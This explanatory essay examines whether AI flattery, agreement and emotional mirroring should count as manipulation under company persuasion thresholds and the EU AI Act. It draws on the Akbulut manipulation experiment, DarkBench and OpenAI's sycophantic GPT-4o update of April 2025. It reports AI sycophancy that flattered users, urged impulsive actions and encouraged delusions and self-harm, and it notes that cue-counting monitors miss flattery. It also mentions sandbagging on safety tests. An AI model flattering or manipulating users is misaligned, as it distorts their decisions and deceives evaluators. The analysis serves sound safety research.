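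Researchers can detect undirected influence by recording each person's starting position. Conlon and Schwardmann did this by comparing people who leaned towards high choices with people who leaned towards low ones. Google DeepMind's researchers count strengthened beliefs separately from reversed ones. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also separates people who switch sides from those who only become more or less convinced, and has a category called "reinforcement" for people who become more certain when the AI agrees with them.

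*The AI's Poker Face* took starting opinions into account and found no sign of amplification. In its voice conversations about feminism, sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, whichever side people started on. People found sycophantic conversations more persuasive, so their impressions would have been a poor guide to whether their opinions had changed. But between 87% and 98% of the conversations in each group were sycophantic, which left few others for comparison, and the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random.

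## Whether flattery is manipulation and whether tests look for it

Google DeepMind's threshold covers only capabilities that are "manipulative", and OpenAI and the EU's Code of Practice both call the risk "harmful manipulation", so whether flattery could count depends partly on the definition of manipulation. Undeserved praise and automatic agreement can both be manipulation under a definition that Google DeepMind researchers helped to write. But the company's researchers left flattery, agreement and mirroring off the list of manipulative tactics they counted in a large experiment.

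### Rational persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. In both, a model's output is likely to convince people to "shape, reinforce, or change" their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation has to meet two conditions instead:

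- **Method:** the output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information.
- **Damage:** it does so in a way that is likely to undermine a person's autonomy or the quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Because of the word "reinforce", an assistant that agrees with everyone could count as manipulative for making the soup seller surer of a plan she already liked, even if nobody was steering her towards anything.

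El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish the harm done by the process of influence from the harm done by its outcome. In their view, manipulation always does some process harm, because it bypasses or overrides a person's reasoning. Outcome harm depends on what the person then believes or does, so rational persuasion can cause it too. For example, good evidence might convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to.

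Flattery that clouded the soup business owner's judgement would have done process harm even if the business did well. Many philosophers still regard such influence as a "pro tanto" wrong, which means that it counts against an action but can be outweighed by something more important. For example, few people would object to using flattery to get a frightened man out of a burning building.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Encouragement to count calories may help one user but harm another who is already underweight. They also think developers can do more about the process, and that people are more likely to choose badly when something has interfered with their reasoning. Google DeepMind's safety framework focuses on outcome harm, so flattery could be manipulation as the company's researchers define it and still fall far below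 the framework's threshold.

### Deserved praise, undeserved praise and agreement

Deserved praise is usually rational persuasion. If the soup seller has worked out her delivery costs carefully and the assistant tells her so, she has learned something true and relevant. The same compliment could mislead her if the assistant kept quiet about cancellations, because she might take praise for one part of the plan as approval of the whole plan.

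Eylon and Heyd's point about true compliments also applies. The assistant might have praised any plan, so an evaluator would also have to see how it responds to bad ones.

Undeserved praise seems to meet the condition about method, at least if the user takes it as an assessment. "Great question!" misleads hardly anyone because people treat it as a pleasantry, but calling a user's plan "brilliant" makes a claim about its quality. Undeserved praise may also exploit people's wish to think well of themselves.

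Undeserved praise less clearly meets the condition about damage. In the experiments on gun control and the number game, the facts or examples people saw seemed to matter more than whether the chatbot validated them. Someone could accept that empty praise is dishonest and still doubt that it makes decisions worse. One could reply that the definition also covers the integrity of decision-making, which might suffer even when the decision stays the same.

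Agreement that results from training may fit the definition better than praise does, although it looks less like manipulation. The assistant misrepresents the soup seller's figures if it tells her they look fine but would have pointed out the missing cancellations to a neutral questioner. The experiments on quarrels and the number game also provide stronger evidence of damage from agreement than there is for praise. But agreeing with a user who is right just gives her accurate information.

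El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their method and likely effect, so an assistant's flattery can qualify without any intent. Later work by their colleagues, Akbulut et al., builds on this 2024 definition but is stricter, describing manipulation as "deliberately" getting around a person's capacity to reason. That description is easy to apply in their experiment, where the model had a hidden goal. It is harder to apply to an assistant that flatters only because raters once preferred flattering answers.

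### Can something manipulate without intending to?

Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from other influence, and their answers have different consequences for a model that may have no intentions.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), as quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerability. Under this definition, an assistant without intentions can't manipulate anyone, however much it flatters. Its developer could, for example by training it to flatter users so that they come back. Agreement fits the secrecy requirement better than compliments do, because users notice compliments more easily.

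On Robert Noggle's account, manipulation produces a "faulty mental state" in its target, such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to the facts. A soup seller who is 92% sure of a plan that deserves 60% confidence is in a faulty state however she got there. But a definition based only on that state would ignore the assistant's intentions and count honest errors as manipulation. If the assistant gave her the wrong cancellation rate by mistake, she would also have a false belief, though few people would call that manipulation.

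Michael Klenk argued in a 2022 paper that manipulation is sometimes hidden but "always careless". On this view, a manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person any real reasons. An honest mistake, such as looking up a cancellation rate and getting it wrong, isn't manipulation, because the person was trying to supply a reason.

Carelessness comes closest to describing flattery by an assistant. Eylon and Heyd's flatterer gives compliments that don't depend on whether they are true, and training can similarly strengthen agreement because it scores well, whether or not the user is right. Calling a model careless is still odd, because the word normally implies that someone should have taken care. The developer should have taken that care, so it may make more sense to apply Klenk's test to the developer's choices than to the assistant's replies.

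Google DeepMind's announcement of the Akbulut study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), uses a narrower definition than any of these. It describes harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". This makes a bad outcome part of the definition, whereas Akbulut and colleagues say that manipulation does process harm whether or not it succeeds. Flattery that clouded someone's judgement but did no further damage would therefore count as harmful manipulation under their definition but not under King's.

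### What European law prohibits

The EU's AI Act makes some manipulation illegal. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, explains that Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- **Supply or use:** someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
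- **Distortion:** the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect.
- **Harm:** this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines may cover flattery that nobody planned, although the word "purposefully" seems to rule it out. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines describe manipulative techniques as ones that exploit things like cognitive biases and psychological vulnerabilities. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the guidelines do not require human intent to deceive. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company took appropriate steps to prevent it. A developer that knew its training encouraged sycophancy and did nothing about it would find that exemption hard to use.

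The condition about distortion is harder to meet in the soup seller's case. The techniques must noticeably impair her ability to make an informed decision and lead her to one she would not otherwise have made, but she was about to invest before the assistant replied. An experiment could show that flattery leads 10 more people in every 100 to invest, but not which 10. This might be enough to show that a system distorts a group's behaviour, which the Act also covers, but it would not prove that flattery changed her decision.

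The harm condition is easier to meet than the company thresholds. Financial loss counts, and the relevant factors under the guidelines are how severe and widespread the harm is, whether it accumulates, whether it can be undone, and how vulnerable the person is. Losing $20,000 of savings could plausibly count as significant harm, though it is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

Under the guidelines, persuasion is also lawful if it is transparent and gives accurate information, even if it appeals to people's feelings. One example is close to emotional mirroring: a music service may detect a listener's mood and recommend songs to match, as long as it avoids playing too much depressing music. By that reasoning, matching the soup seller's excitement would be acceptable by itself, but perhaps not alongside a misleading account of her plan.

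According to another example in the guidelines, misleading answers that a model produces by hallucinating, or making things up by mistake, are not prohibited if the provider has told users that this can happen. A developer might defend sycophancy by arguing that a warning about it should have the same effect. But the warning that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence.

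A separate rule, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Loneliness and grief are not listed, although the Future of Privacy Forum says the general ban can cover other kinds of vulnerability. A company that used flattery to sell things to lonely adults would therefore probably be judged under the general ban.

These prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but national regulators could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

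### Where researchers rank flattery

El-Sayed and colleagues also used a literature review and workshops with academics to map how AI systems can persuade. They sorted features into six groups and ranked the groups by how likely each is to cause process harm. Praise, sycophancy and mirroring belong to "trust and rapport", which they rated an intermediate risk. The same group includes politeness, claims of shared interests, and statements that suggest a relationship with the user.

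They do not rate it higher because people who trust a speaker are more receptive to good arguments as well as bad ones. A doctor with a pleasant manner, for example, may more easily persuade a patient to have a necessary operation. Deception and manipulative strategies, such as stirring up fear or making someone doubt their own memory, rank higher because they work directly against a person's reasoning.

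They didn't rate trust and rapport lower, because a manipulator can use trust too. They also argue that AI systems have no feelings or bonds with people, so an assistant that seems to care always risks deceiving its user. This objection applies most directly to mirroring, since "I'm so excited for you" can be misleading about the assistant even if the plan is exciting. Personalisation ranks lowest, because fitting a sound argument to the listener can be part of arguing well.

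One flattering conversation can involve features from every group in the ranking, so the ranking helps only a little with flattery. The table shows how the soup seller's assistant might match each group.

| Group | Risk | Matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | Fake expertise: it judges the business with confidence it has no basis for |
| Manipulative strategies | Higher | Unsubstantiated guarantees: it tells her that the plan can't fail |
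| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | Praise, sycophancy and mirroring |
| Anthropomorphism | Intermediate | Simulated emotion: it says that it is thrilled |
| Alteration of choice environment | Intermediate | Cherry-picking: it leaves out the cancellations |
| Personalisation | Lower | Adapting to the user's views: it says less that contradicts her |

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that features can overlap and that their ranking, meant to guide which safeguards to develop first, "is not an exact science". Still, the label an evaluator picks could determine how seriously a developer takes the behaviour. For example, leaving out an inconvenient fact is an intermediate risk if the evaluator calls it cherry-picking, but a lower risk if they call it adapting to the user's views.

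The reasons for the intermediate rating also apply better to praise than to sycophancy. The rating is based on the idea that rapport makes other influence easier, but a model that agrees with a wrong sum has already misinformed the user, even if it builds no trust.

The evidence behind the rating for praise was thin. El-Sayed and colleagues relied on Fogg and Nass's 1997 study of 41 people for the effect of praise on trust and rapport, and they called for more research on praise.

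### Google DeepMind's experiment

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published the largest test of AI manipulation to use this framework. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

In the finance studies, participants chose between a steady fund and a risky one. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal such as ending federal funding for American public broadcasters or replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that may cause grogginess and a slower one with few side effects.

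Besides the control group with its one-sided cards, each study had two groups who talked to a model with a hidden goal. The researchers told one group's model to use manipulative tactics and the other group's model not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

The researchers counted flipped beliefs and strengthened ones, but a belief counted as strengthened only if the participant moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who began at 60 out of 100 had to reach 80. In the earlier example, investing makes sense at a two-thirds chance of success. If the soup seller went from 60 to 75, she would pass that point but would not count as having a stronger belief.

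The researchers also measured behaviour in two ways. They asked participants to make a commitment that cost no money, such as signing a petition or agreeing to talk to a financial or health adviser, and then invited them to give up or risk some of their bonus, for example by donating it to a campaign group or staking it on their chosen investment. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

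The table gives the odds ratio for each outcome compared with the cards. The first number in each cell is for the model told to use manipulative tactics, and the second is for the model given only a goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief grew stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment without money | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
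| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effects were by far the largest in finance. Among people who already leaned towards the model's choice or had no preference, 49% became much more committed to it after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, compared with 42% for the goal-only model and 17% for the cards. Behaviour changed less, with about 62%, 60% and 52% of the three groups, respectively, staking part of their bonus.

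In the health study, the goal-only model strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants found the model repetitive and less helpful on this topic, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were also more persuasive than the cards in the other studies, which may explain part of the difference between topics.

In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to commit to something, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. A test that measured only beliefs would have missed their higher rate of commitment. King cautions that the laboratory results do not necessarily predict what people do in ordinary life.

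The strengthening results are the most relevant to sycophancy, because the model was mostly arguing for what people already favoured. They show that a conversation can make people much more committed to a preference they already have. But the model was also trying to persuade them and could say a lot about the funds, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from agreement.

### The tactics that researchers counted

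Akbulut and colleagues separately counted how often the model used eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against an out-group or blaming it unfairly
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

The eight cues came from earlier work by El-Sayed and colleagues, and most resemble the features grouped there under manipulative strategies. After consulting outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, the researchers chose the cues they considered most important for detecting threats to people's ability to deliberate. None comes from that work's trust and rapport group.

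A few kinds of flattery might still fit one of the definitions. An assistant that told the soup seller she was certain to be rich within a year could be making a false promise, which the researchers define as offering a reward that is highly unlikely to materialise. Calling her plan brilliant and agreeing with her about demand would not fit any of the definitions.

In the questionnaire in the appendices, participants were asked whether the model was knowledgeable, balanced, engaging and enjoyable, and whether its main priority was helping them to decide well. No question covered praise, agreement or feeling understood. Enjoyment is a poor substitute for those missing questions, because people enjoyed the policy conversations slightly more than the finance ones, but the finance conversations had much larger effects on beliefs.

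Another AI model counted the cues, but only in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had told the tested model to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on out-groups and appeals to guilt.

In the policy studies, this large difference in tactics had no statistically detectable effect on any of the four outcomes. Across all three topics, the two versions of the model differed detectably on only 3 of 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health, and the version with manipulative instructions had the larger effect each time. Akbulut and colleagues therefore treat the frequency of manipulative cues as an unreliable guide to a model's influence.

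The researchers also looked at whether particular cues were associated with success. Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those that turned people against an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings were more likely to. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not randomly assign individual cues. The model may have used fear and guilt mainly when people were already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

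### What leaving out flattery means

If Gemini flattered participants, any effect would be included in the odds ratios, because those measure the effect of the whole conversation. But nobody counted instances of flattery, so the researchers can't tell how common it was, whether both versions of the model used it equally, or whether people who received more of it were easier to persuade.

This makes the similar results in the policy studies harder to interpret. The two versions used the eight cues at very different rates but had similar effects, so much of the persuasion probably came from something they shared. Facts are the most likely explanation, given what Hackenburg and colleagues found about political opinions. Agreement and warmth could also have contributed, and the published figures can't rule that out.

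The omission matters more for an ordinary assistant, which has no side to argue for. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated users. When they told the model only to help the user reach a decision, 1.9% of its responses contained any of the eight cues, compared with 64.5% when they told it to manipulate the user. An assistant could score almost perfectly on this measure while flattering people as regularly as the ordinary assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did.

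Adding flattery to the list would be difficult but possible. The AI judge agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples of the existing cues, but matched human labels on only 57% of a set chosen to include hard cases. Flattery could be even harder to detect, because a false deadline is usually false whoever hears it, whereas recognising excessive praise also requires a standard for how much praise is deserved, like the one Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues devised.

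Akbulut and colleagues suggest that later studies could look at mental health, companionship and romance, where a model's warmth may matter more than in a conversation about railways or farm subsidies.

Other tests do look for sycophancy. In 2025, Kran and colleagues released DarkBench, a benchmark for manipulative design patterns in language models. Akbulut and colleagues list sycophancy among the patterns it covers, along with "sneaking" and tactics for keeping users engaged. Researchers can therefore score sycophancy as a manipulative behaviour, not only as a problem of accuracy.

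DarkBench tests a model's response to one message at a time, so it can't show how praise or agreement builds up over a conversation. It also has no human participants, so it can't measure changes in belief. Akbulut and colleagues object to relying on such benchmarks because whether manipulation succeeds depends on the person as well as the model.

A poor DarkBench result for the soup seller's assistant would therefore not show whether she would have invested anyway. A study like Google DeepMind's could show that more people invest after talking to the assistant without revealing that it had flattered them. Running both tests on the same model would still not connect the results, because the flattery and the investments would come from different conversations.

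## Arguments for and against counting crude tactics

The case for counting flattery, agreement and mirroring towards a persuasion threshold rests on three premises:

- **Purpose:** persuasion thresholds exist to flag models that could cause severe harm by changing what people believe and do.
- **Effect:** the harm depends on how far beliefs and actions change, however much or little skill it took to change them.
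- **Influence:** flattery, agreement and mirroring do change some people's beliefs and actions.

Someone who accepts all three should want evaluators to include these tactics when they measure a model's influence. But it doesn't follow that flattery alone could push a model over a threshold, because its effects would also have to be large.

### Objections about what thresholds are for

Critics can object that thresholds concern capability, whereas flattery is a propensity. Any modern model can flatter, so testing whether it can is pointless. Models differ in how often they flatter unprompted, and a developer can change that with a little more training. A dangerous capability is harder to deal with, because a determined criminal may be able to elicit it even from a model trained to refuse. OpenAI therefore runs its capability tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse.

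But winning people over with praise is also a capability, and a fraudster could instruct a model to do it. Developers sometimes count propensities too. OpenAI's list of risks it is still researching includes a model's "ability and propensity" to underperform deliberately in safety tests. Both deliberate underperformance and flattery by default can cause harm without anyone misusing the model, so it matters what a model does without being instructed.

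Another objection is that the safeguards don't address the problem. The soup seller is a legitimate user of a model that its developer chose to release, and the fault lies in the model's training. Protecting the model's weights from theft, checking users' identities and closing suspicious accounts don't help her.

This is a good reason not to attach those safeguards to flattery, but not a reason to ignore flattery. The safeguards Google DeepMind lists for released models also include further safety training and monitoring, which could both reduce sycophancy. A threshold could require a developer to retrain a model without requiring tighter security.

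Critics might also say that a threshold every agreeable assistant crosses would trigger nothing useful. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework in 2025 because they had played no operational part in its work. A level that every model reached could likewise serve no operational purpose.

Whether a threshold that counts crude tactics is useful depends on where the developer sets it. A threshold for any flattery at all would be useless. A threshold of, for example, 5 extra bad investments per 100 users compared with a candid assistant could separate some models from others, because models differ in how one-sided their advice is. Even if every model failed, the test could still be good, since the whole industry might have a problem. Choosing the number is harder, and nobody yet has the data to do it well.

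### Objections about skill and abundance

One objection to the premise that only the effect matters is that skill helps predict future effects. Evaluators can't test a model on every topic and every kind of person. A model that argues skillfully about pensions can probably argue well about vaccines, whereas flattery mostly strengthens what someone already thinks. If so, skilled argument is a more worrying sign than flattery, even when both have the same effect in a test.

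This would be a strong objection if observable tactics predicted results, but the frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict success in experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. They had hoped it might, because developers could then judge a model before release by reading its replies, without recruiting thousands of people. Flattery is also quite general, since an assistant can agree with anyone about anything.

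A more serious objection is that people and older chatbots already flatter. Several thresholds count only the harm that a model adds to some baseline, so flattery by a new model may add little that counts.

One reply is that assistants change how much flattery people get and when, even if the compliments are the same. The soup seller's friends might praise her plan twice a month, and one of them might ask about cancellations. An assistant can praise every draft on the evening she writes it. Human flatterers also act independently, so on any given day some people get too much praise and others too little. By contrast, a developer can make an assistant more flattering to all its users within a day or two.

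Comparing each new model with the last can also miss a gradual rise in flattery. If each model flatters slightly more than the one before, every comparison shows only a small increase, and no one reviews the total. OpenAI has a partial protection against this kind of drift for the risks it tracks. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. It has no such rule for persuasion, which it no longer tracks.

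The abundance objection is therefore stronger against counting a single compliment than against counting constant flattery from one source. The size of the difference is unknown because most of the experiments lasted a single session.

### Objections about the size of the harm

Even if flattery shifts opinions by a few points on a scale, that effect may fall far short of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The most direct tests suggest that validation and warmth do little to change beliefs by themselves, and that agreement and one-sided information do more.

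Supporters of counting flattery can answer that small harms add up. Akbulut and colleagues argue this about manipulation in general, which is partly why they treat minor harm in an experiment as a possible sign of large harm across society. Harm can also build up for one person, even if flattery never becomes more effective. Suppose flattery has a 1% chance of tipping each decision the wrong way, and someone consults an assistant about 50 decisions in a year. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it tips at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

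The idea that the influence itself grows has less support. Certainty did not increase during the three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, although the result might differ in a longer trial.

Flattery may also have more effect when combined with other methods. It could keep someone talking long enough to hear more one-sided facts, or make them trust a later recommendation. An evaluator who attributed all the persuasion to the facts would then underestimate the effect of flattery. However, the effect on later recommendations is still untested.

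Some individuals could cause great harm by themselves. If misplaced confidence led a finance minister to overestimate revenue by 1% in a $500 billion budget, the gap would be $5 billion. An average across thousands of ordinary participants would not show this risk. But many officials can catch a mistake in a budget, whereas nobody has to check the soup seller's spreadsheet, so the risk is greatest when powerful people make decisions alone.

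### An illustration of scale

A small shift in the average can have a large effect on rare actions. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any assistant's behavior.

Suppose everyone has a score for how inclined they are to take some drastic step, such as putting all their savings into one plan. The scores follow a bell curve, and people act only if they reach a fixed threshold three standard deviations above the average, which about 1,350 people in every million do. If flattery raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, the threshold is only 2.9 standard deviations above the new average, and about 1,870 people per million reach it. This small change in the average person's score leads 38% more people to act.

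The table shows the same shift with lower bars.

| Score needed to act | People per million who act without the shift | With the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above average | 158,700 | 184,100 | 16% |
| 2 standard deviations | 22,750 | 28,720 | 26% |
| 3 standard deviations | 1,350 | 1,870 | 38% |

Rarer actions show a larger percentage increase but fewer extra people.

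The result depends on the shape of the curve. With a logistic curve, which looks similar in the middle but has thicker tails, the number of people who pass the highest bar rises by only 20%, from about 4,310 to 5,170 per million. The result also assumes that the shift reaches people who are already close to acting and lasts until they act. If flattery moved only people near the average, almost nobody would cross the bar.

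The most important assumption is the direction of the shift. When Conlon and Schwardmann tested an ordinary, mildly sycophantic assistant, people who leaned towards a high choice ended up about 0.1 standard deviations lower than they would have without it. If that held for people near the bar, the number who act would fall from 1,350 to about 970 per million. The illustration therefore supports concern about assistants that flatter and leave out the drawbacks, but not about all flattering ones.

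Whether the extra cases amount to severe harm depends on the action. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If all of them shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, and the bar for acting were three standard deviations above the average, about 258,000 more people would act. If each lost $20,000, the total would be about $5 billion, far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the action killed 1 in 100 of them, about 2,600 people would die, which would meet the definition. No study has measured such a shift for a dangerous action, so this arithmetic shows only that small average effects can't be assumed harmless.

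### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has already released a model that was too sycophantic by its own standards. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These behaviours include all three crude tactics, and none of them was planned.

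Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed to a case much like the soup seller's, in which ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea and urged the person to invest $30,000 in it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the model had encouraged grand delusions and self-harm.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These ratings can favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

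OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it:

- **Automated tests** of the model's abilities and behaviour mostly looked good, but none of the tests that decided whether to release a model tracked sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about its tone and style.
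- **A trial with a small share of users** compared the new version with the old one, and the users seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI researchers were working on emotional mirroring and reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. When the testers' doubts conflicted with the good results, OpenAI relied on the results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was arguably the most misleading check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model can exploit its evaluators' quirks so that its answers look better without being better. A trial that measures how much users like a model tends to reward this. But the trial also compared real users of two versions, which most safety tests don't do. If OpenAI had asked some of those users, with their consent, to judge a business plan with a known flaw, it could have measured whether the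 new version impaired their judgement.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if it could not measure them perfectly.

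### Would a persuasion threshold have caught it?

OpenAI had no persuasion threshold when it released the update. Ten days earlier, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had announced that the company would handle persuasion by other means. The new framework might not have applied to the update anyway. It covers new frontier models, but incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and this update mainly changed the model's manner. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler had criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

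The old threshold would probably have missed the problem too. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* rated the original model as barely medium for persuasion, and OpenAI's rules would have blocked the update only if it had reached the high level.

The tests behind that rating also measured political persuasion rather than flattery. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were not more persuasive overall, although they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. In a separate study of its voice mode with more than 3,800 people, conversations with GPT-4o shifted political preferences 65% as much as conversations with a person did, and the effect had almost disappeared a week later. A model that had learned to praise every user's business plan could have had the same scores.

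Google DeepMind had no manipulation level until that September, but its current rules would have left a similar gap. The company repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and it is not clear that a change in personality would qualify.

A test of propensity would have had the best chance of detecting the sycophancy. Anthropic researchers published a way to measure sycophancy in 2023. Adler says OpenAI should have had such tests, but questions what they would have shown. For example, a test that checks whether a model gives up correct answers under pressure might not detect one that praises terrible ideas.

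Monitoring after release exposed the problem within about three days. This supports OpenAI's current view that monitoring may be the best way to address many manipulation risks. But monitoring worked because the flattery was so blatant that people complained and shared examples. Users are much worse at noticing subtle agreement, so an update that made ChatGPT agree slightly more often could have stayed in place for months.

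How much harm the update did is unknown, because nobody has published a comparison of the decisions people made with the old and new versions. The incident shows that a developer can accidentally release a highly sycophantic model, but it doesn't show that the model met any definition of severe harm.

### Four ways to treat crude tactics

Developers could deal with flattery in at least four ways, and they could use more than one.

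| Design | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count any measured effect, whatever the tactic | Flattery that changes decisions, even by accident | Slow effects, and effects on unusual or powerful people | A large experiment for each model |
| Let the model flatter freely during capability tests | The most that flattery could do, including for a fraudster | How often the ordinary assistant flatters | An extra group in an experiment |
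| Set a separate limit on sycophancy | A change in the assistant's habits | Whether those habits affect anyone's decisions | Little money, but a risk of needlessly harsh assistants |
| Use behaviour rules outside the thresholds | Harms too small for any severe-harm threshold | Cases where the developer overrides its own rules | Very little, but outsiders have no fixed limit to hold the developer to |

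**Counting any effect** follows most directly from the argument for including flattery. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's yellow line does this, as did OpenAI's old levels. Google DeepMind's manipulation level comes close, but it requires "manipulative" capabilities and counts only misuse.

The main drawback is that testing requires so many participants. Akbulut and colleagues needed about 10,000 people to test a single model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so testing each one this thoroughly would have taken about 50,000 people. Researchers also can't ethically let participants lose their savings to see whether flattery causes it, so they have to use small stakes and estimate what might happen with larger ones.

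To let the model flatter freely, testers would tell it to praise, agree and mirror without restriction in some of the tests. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model similar instructions for other tactics, but no developer appears to have done so for flattery.

The GPT-4o update shows an advantage of this design. If OpenAI had already measured what a very flattering GPT-4o could do, it would have known roughly how bad an accidental increase in flattery might be, without running a new experiment for every change in personality.

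Testing an assistant that always flatters also takes fewer participants than testing an ordinary one that flatters some of the time. Suppose 25 in 100 people with weak plans invest after talking to a candid assistant, and 35 in 100 invest after talking to one that always flatters them. Researchers would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the ordinary assistant flatters 30% of people, 28 in 100 would invest, and researchers would need about 3,400 people in each group.

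The weakness is that the result does not measure flattery's effect in ordinary use. To estimate that, a developer would have to multiply the result by how often the assistant flatters people. In this example, flattery adds 10 investors per 100 people who receive it. If a million people ask about weak plans and the assistant flatters 30% of them, flattery adds 30,000 investors. Cutting the rate to 5% through further training would reduce that number to 5,000.

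**A separate limit on sycophancy** would directly control how often models are sycophantic. xAI comes closest to this design. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) names a sycophancy test and cites the GPT-4o incident, but sets no limit on the score. The 2026 version says the company trains its models against sycophancy. Google DeepMind could put a limit in its lower tier of tracked capability levels.

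These tests need no human participants, so they are cheap enough to run on every update, but choosing what to measure is difficult. Anthropic checked real conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. According to results quoted by Willison, it found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, the two topics that stood out. One overall limit could hide such differences. If 2% of conversations were about spirituality and 38% of those were sycophantic, compared with 5% of the rest, the overall rate would be under 6%. Separate limits for sensitive topics would solve this.

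A developer could also train a model to pass the test without fixing the underlying habit, for example by removing words like "brilliant" while the model still agrees with users. A limit also helps only if the developer respects it. In August 2025, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the company's stated limit of 50%. xAI argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant.

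Behaviour rules are OpenAI's main approach. They can address harms such as a bad investment or a broken friendship, which no threshold for catastrophes would cover, and a developer can revise them quickly. They also suit a problem that comes from training, because they describe how the model should behave.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but no test enforced that rule and nothing obliged OpenAI to delay the release. Adler told Fortune (2025) it was "concerning" that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. Mowshowitz makes a broader objection to relying on measures outside the framework. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but denies that this lets OpenAI "off the hook".

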